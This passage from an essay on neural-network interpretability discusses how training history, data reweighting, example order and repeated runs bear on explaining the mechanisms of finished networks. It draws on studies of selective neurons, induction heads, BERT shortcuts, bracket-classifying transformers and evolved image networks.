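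Calling early selectivity "essential" overstates this evidence. Only a strong penalty did harm, and at a twentieth of that strength the starting time made little difference. That also helps explain why Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity from the start without harm. Networks slowly recovered if the team lifted the penalty after the first few epochs. A strong penalty could also disrupt an untrained network's learning in ways unrelated to anything useful the selective neurons were doing. In the first few epochs, the penalised networks' predictions favoured some classes over others. The team does not know how early selectivity helps.

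Biderman and colleagues used selective neurons as an example of something that seemed useful until researchers studied training, but ablation of finished networks had already suggested that these neurons did little. Ranadive and colleagues cite work from 2018 that found this, and they repeated the experiment on their finished ResNet-50s. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random in the early and middle layers, but more in the last layers. They removed neurons cumulatively, so backup copies among the selective neurons are a less likely explanation for the smaller damage than if they had removed one neuron at a time.

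The training history therefore corrected a possible inference that neurons with little present use had never been useful, but it did not change the conclusion about what these neurons do now. The correction depends mainly on the penalty experiment. Ablating selective neurons did more damage at early checkpoints than at later ones, though less clearly in one of the three groups of layers. However, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones throughout training.

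### Changing the data to change the structure

Researchers can also alter a structure indirectly, by changing what the network learns from. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from susceptibilities, which estimate how the network's internal structure would respond if a piece of training data counted for slightly more. If χ is the table of these responses and dh is a small change in the weighting of the data, then the expected structural change is

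dμ = χ dh.

Patterning reverses the calculation. It starts from a chosen structural change and solves for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. For instance, if giving one kind of text 10 per cent more weight raises a structural measure by 2 units, raising it by 1 unit should take 5 per cent more weight.

Wang and Murfet tried this on the two-layer language model from the earlier studies of developmental stages and the spacing fin. They used susceptibilities to identify tokens that continue a repeated sequence, then multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each value. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With 2 and 4, they formed sooner and more strongly. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

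Induction heads predictably fail to form when training no longer rewards the predictions they make. The graded response is more informative, because it shows that the amount of reward affects when the heads form and how many form. The intervention was not perfectly selective, since setting the reward to 0 also somewhat changed the susceptibilities for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

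They also changed the data by hand to test the spacing fin, a cluster of tokens arranged by how many spaces come before them. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the fin lost its shape. When they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets and other delimiters. These results support the idea that the fin reflects run length and that training forms it in response to long runs, but they don't show how the model counts.

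In another experiment, transformers learned to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `)(`. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals, but only checking the nesting gives the right answer on the omitted sequences.

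When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, and retrained 100 models on each modified data set. Models trained on the original data averaged 0.310 accuracy on the missing sequences. Adding examples like (()))), which is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, raised the nesting solution's coefficient. All 100 models trained with these examples compared the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, and average accuracy on the missing sequences fell to 0.004.

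A second kind of example raised the average to 0.497, as the researchers had hoped, but for a different reason than they expected. They had designed these examples to raise the coefficient of the totals solution. Instead, the coefficients of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell much more. If the researchers had looked only at the retrained models, the result would have seemed to confirm their explanation. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes very small changes.

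The result is some evidence that the theory can predict what gradient descent will learn, although Wang and Murfet still call the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis. It does not show that anyone needs the training history to identify a particular model's method, because the missing sequences reveal which rule the finished model follows.

### The altered network

An experimenter who prevents a structure from forming ends up with a different network, which may work differently from the original. In the two-unit example, suppose the engineer holds the first unit's outgoing weight at 0 and trains the second. The second unit's weight rises to 6, and the network still computes 6 relu(x). She can conclude that the network can learn this function without the first unit, but not that the first unit does nothing in the original network, where zeroing it cuts the output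 at x = 3 from 18 to 12.

The same problem affects the BERT experiment. The penalised models still had most of their grammatical ability, but they may have acquired it in a way that normal models don't use, so we can't infer from their score how much of a normal model's grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention.

One reply is that claims about development are about the training process, so an altered run is the right comparison. For example, researchers can only find the effect of penalising selectivity in the first epoch by training a network under that penalty. This reply is convincing for claims about how structures arise, provided that researchers compare enough runs to distinguish the effect from random variation. It doesn't apply to claims about what a structure currently does in a particular network.

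Another reply is that ablation also puts the network into an unfamiliar state, as Saphra warns. But ablation is a smaller change, because it leaves every other weight as it was in the original network, while a change early in training may alter all of them.

Experimenters can make the alteration smaller or later and check how far the two networks have diverged. An altered run that branches off from a late checkpoint shares most of its history with the original, but by then the structure may already have affected training. Even a brief early change can have lasting effects. Chen and colleagues compared normal BERT models with models trained under a penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. The difference between the two groups' predictions eventually stabilised, but at a higher level than the average difference between two normal models with different seeds.

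Altered training can still provide evidence about how the original network works now. When many structures form just as a network's grammar improves, the timing is weak evidence that any one of them caused the improvement. But if delaying only one structure also delays the improvement, the others become less plausible explanations, and that structure becomes a better candidate for ablation. The ablation has to be done on the original network, because the parts needed during training may not be the parts the trained network relies on.

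## Networks that reach the same behaviour by different histories

Training is partly random, so researchers can produce different training histories by training the same kind of network several times. Two runs may end with equally good performance but different weights. Several teams have compared such networks, and their results show how differences in history affect the final network and whether those effects can be detected without knowing the history.

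### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. In one task, MNLI, the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. Some copies learned the shortcut of judging that the second sentence followed whenever it reused the words of the first. Such a copy would conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the cat scared the dog.

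To compare two finished models, the team averaged their weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. A barrier separates the models if the loss of a mixture rises above a straight line drawn between their two losses. For example, if the models have losses of 0.40 and 0.50, the line passes through 0.45 at the midpoint, so an equal mixture with a loss of 0.70 gives a barrier of 0.25 there. The team measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between models and used it to sort them into two basins. Models in the smaller basin tended to use the word-overlap shortcut. Those in the larger basin mostly avoided it but tended to make a mistake based more on grammar, such as concluding "the dog barked" from "if the dog barked, the cat ran".

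Two networks separated by a barrier may still compute in the same way. Suppose one network computes relu(x) + relu(−x), with incoming weights of 1 and −1, and another has the same two units in the opposite order. Both return the absolute value of x, but averaging their incoming weights produces a network that returns 0 for every input. Juneja and colleagues therefore used a method that matches neurons between runs. They found the neurons already in corresponding positions, but acknowledge that the method might have missed some reordering. The two groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so the basins may reflect more than the choice of shortcut.

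All of this work used finished models. In The Gradient, Saphra describes checkpoints from a second task, recognising paraphrased questions. Those checkpoints showed that one cluster was not just an earlier stage of the other. The models that moved towards the other cluster were shortcut models near the boundary.

Continuing to train the finished models could have ruled out the earlier-stage explanation too. Whether that explanation is correct also doesn't affect what a finished model does now, since a model that would abandon its shortcut after another thousand training steps still uses it.

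### Attention patterns in bracket classifiers

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's, varying the number of layers and heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. A model could fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing bracket totals. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the kinds of sequence it was trained on. On sequences with equal totals but incorrect nesting, the models fell into three clusters. Models in one cluster behaved as if they checked the nesting, and models in another as if they compared totals. Those in the third, a small cluster, accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket.

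Li and colleagues asked whether a model's attention on familiar sequences could predict which rule it would follow on the new ones. They looked at how attention heads treated violations, which are positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `)(()`, only the first position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the familiar sequences that contained both. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned that rule.

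To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, the team forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position. The result depended on which type of hierarchical head the model had.

| Type of head | What it attends to | Effect of the ablation on the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Violations | Weakened it |
| Sign-matching | Violations if the last position is one, other positions if not | Strengthened it |

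Sign-matching heads were thus good evidence that a model followed the nesting rule, even though they interfered with it. Li and colleagues also trained 79 models to turn English statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but ablating them left its behaviour essentially unchanged. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a related problem in transformers trained on brackets. Their attention patterns can be easy to read but misleading, because information can bypass attention through the residual stream.

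The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by an average of only 0.6 per cent. Its effects on familiar and new sequences were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing only familiar sequences would have missed most of what these heads do.

Li and colleagues used training history to help explain the third cluster, which contained only one-layer models trained without weight decay. The first-bracket rule misclassifies half of the incorrect familiar sequences, so these models must have used something else on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the models retain a vestigial circuit for the rule and suppress it only on familiar sequences. In support, they found that one-layer models that ended up comparing totals had often gone through a phase in training when their accuracy on the new sequences matched that of the first-bracket models.

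This history plausibly explains where the rule came from, but the new sequences alone were enough to show that the finished models follow it. If the circuit exists, it is vestigial only on familiar data, because it determines the answer on other data. The researchers did not need checkpoints to reject the idea that sign-matching heads are vestigial, because weight decay tends to remove structures that a network no longer needs, and these heads were more common in models trained with it.

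### One image from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose histories differ more sharply. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network generated each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm produced new pictures by changing the networks' weights and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form without changing its computation, then trained a network of the same form by gradient descent, from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

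Each network's only input is a position in the picture, so each hidden unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. That network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contained far more, most of them irregular patchworks, and had no clear symmetry before the output.

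The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull appear to wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. A smaller example shows why two networks with identical outputs can respond so differently to a change in one weight. One network computes w|x| with a single weight, w. Another computes a relu(x) + b relu(−x), using a for positive inputs and b for negative ones. When all three weights are 1, both networks return |x|.

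| Change | Output at x = −5 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, either network | 5 | 5 |
| w raised to 1.2 | 6 | 6 |
| a raised to 1.2 | 5 | 6 |

The evidence for this difference is mostly visual. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, though they published the full set, and analysed only two other pictures in similar depth. They report the same contrast after changing many weights together in random directions, which makes it less likely that the result depends on looking at individual units.

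Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order in which features formed. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull, so later networks could build on it. But the two histories also differ in that Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and its networks started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced larger networks than the originals. They take this as a hint that the lack of a target matters more than the choice of algorithm. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the order in which features formed.

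The two networks produce identical pictures, but their final weights show how they differ internally. Someone who knew nothing about Picbreeder could draw the hidden units, change the weights and find everything the team found about how each network works. The networks' histories may explain why one is better organised.

Any two runs that end with different mechanisms must also end with different weights. Training history is needed to tell two runs apart only when they end with identical weights, like those of the two engineers.

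### Traces of training order

Researchers can recover some of a model's history without checkpoints. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on facts about famous people. They replaced each name with an invented one so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. They then asked the finished model new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the order of training.

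A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy when tested on people not used to train it. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It also failed on a model without fine-tuning and when trained on shuffled labels.

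Much of the trace faded with further training, but some persisted. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent. The team also matched the groups on several simple properties, such as activation size and the model's confidence, but these did not fully explain the result.

The probe reads activations, but the model computes those from its final weights and the question, so the weights must contain the trace. The record is incomplete, though. When the team trained again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, and tripling the training on a group also moved it in that direction. A group's position therefore depends on both how recently and how much the model trained on it. The researchers also needed to know the true order for some people to train the probe. Most importantly for the study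 of mechanisms, the trace concerns when the model learned about particular people and does not show when any head or circuit formed.

### What the order of examples contributes

The order of training examples can affect a network because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and is trained on two examples, A and B. The best value for the weight is 1 on A and 3 on B, and each step moves the weight halfway to the current example's best value. Training on A first moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 1.75, while training on B first moves it to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

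*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a much larger effect. LeDoux trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs. The experiment compared four orderings of the same pairs, with the same network design and optimiser.

| Order of examples | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted so that a rises in steps of 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5 per cent |
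| One random order, repeated in every epoch | 99.5 per cent |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30 per cent after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer, the same in every epoch | Did not learn the task |

The two successful orderings reached 99.5 per cent within 659 epochs. The controls rule out differences in the examples, but they don't isolate the effect of sequence. Training used batches of 256 pairs, so fixing the order also fixed which pairs shared a batch. None of the four orderings kept the batches the same and shuffled only their sequence, which would have separated the two effects.

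The size of the effect may also depend on the amount of data. In a preliminary experiment on arithmetic modulo 97, using about a quarter of the possible pairs, a new random order in every epoch also worked. The fixed orders were only about 20 per cent faster, and that comparison used a single seed.

LeDoux estimates that order-dependent effects make up about 85 per cent of the size of each epoch's accumulated gradient. The figure was about the same for the random ordering that failed, so it does not measure what the network learns from order. LeDoux also distinguishes the total effect of order from the part that helps learning.

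In the run with steps of 99, the order also affected which frequency the network learned. Within three epochs, the network settled on a main frequency of 101, close to 9,973 divided by 99, which is about 100.7. Someone decoding the finished network as Nanda did could find that frequency in its weights and work out how the network adds without knowing about the steps of 99. They would need to know about the steps to explain why the network learned that frequency.

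### Recurrence across runs

Repeated runs can show which events in training were bound to happen and which were accidents, which a single training history cannot do even with a checkpoint at every step. They also provide the rates needed to calculate the likelihood ratio, such as how often a type of head appears in networks that follow the nesting rule and in networks that don't. Li and colleagues trained 15 models with each combination of settings, which let them compare hundreds of finished networks. A comparison like theirs needs no checkpoints, so repeated runs and training histories are separate kinds of evidence.

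Finding a structure in every one of a few training runs is only weak evidence that it is inevitable. A structure that forms in 55 per cent of runs will appear in every one of five runs about one time in 20. A structure that forms in 82 per cent of runs has about the same chance of appearing in every one of 15.

A structure may also recur because the runs had something in common. LeDoux found the same main frequency with every seed tested, but those runs shared an ordering that favoured it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found nearly parallel training-order directions in four separate fine-tuning runs, and they suspect the direction already existed in the model all four started from. Changing only the seed cannot show how much a structure depends on the data, the architecture or a shared starting model.

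Finding the same structure in many models also does not establish what it does. Sign-matching heads appeared in many models that followed the nesting rule, but ablation showed that these heads worked against the rule.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a structure because it is rare. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across random seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of what training usually produces, but it can be wrong for a particular network. Few training runs of the two-unit network from random weights would end with outgoing weights near 2 and 4, but in a network that has those weights, the first unit still supplies a third of the output.

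*Position* makes a similar distinction between methods for tracing behaviour to training data. One method estimates what would happen on average if researchers reshuffled the data and trained again, and another estimates how each example affected one particular model. The results can differ because examples seen later in training have more influence. Likewise, a company deploying one fine-tuned copy of BERT needs to know whether that copy relies on word overlap, even if most copies don't.
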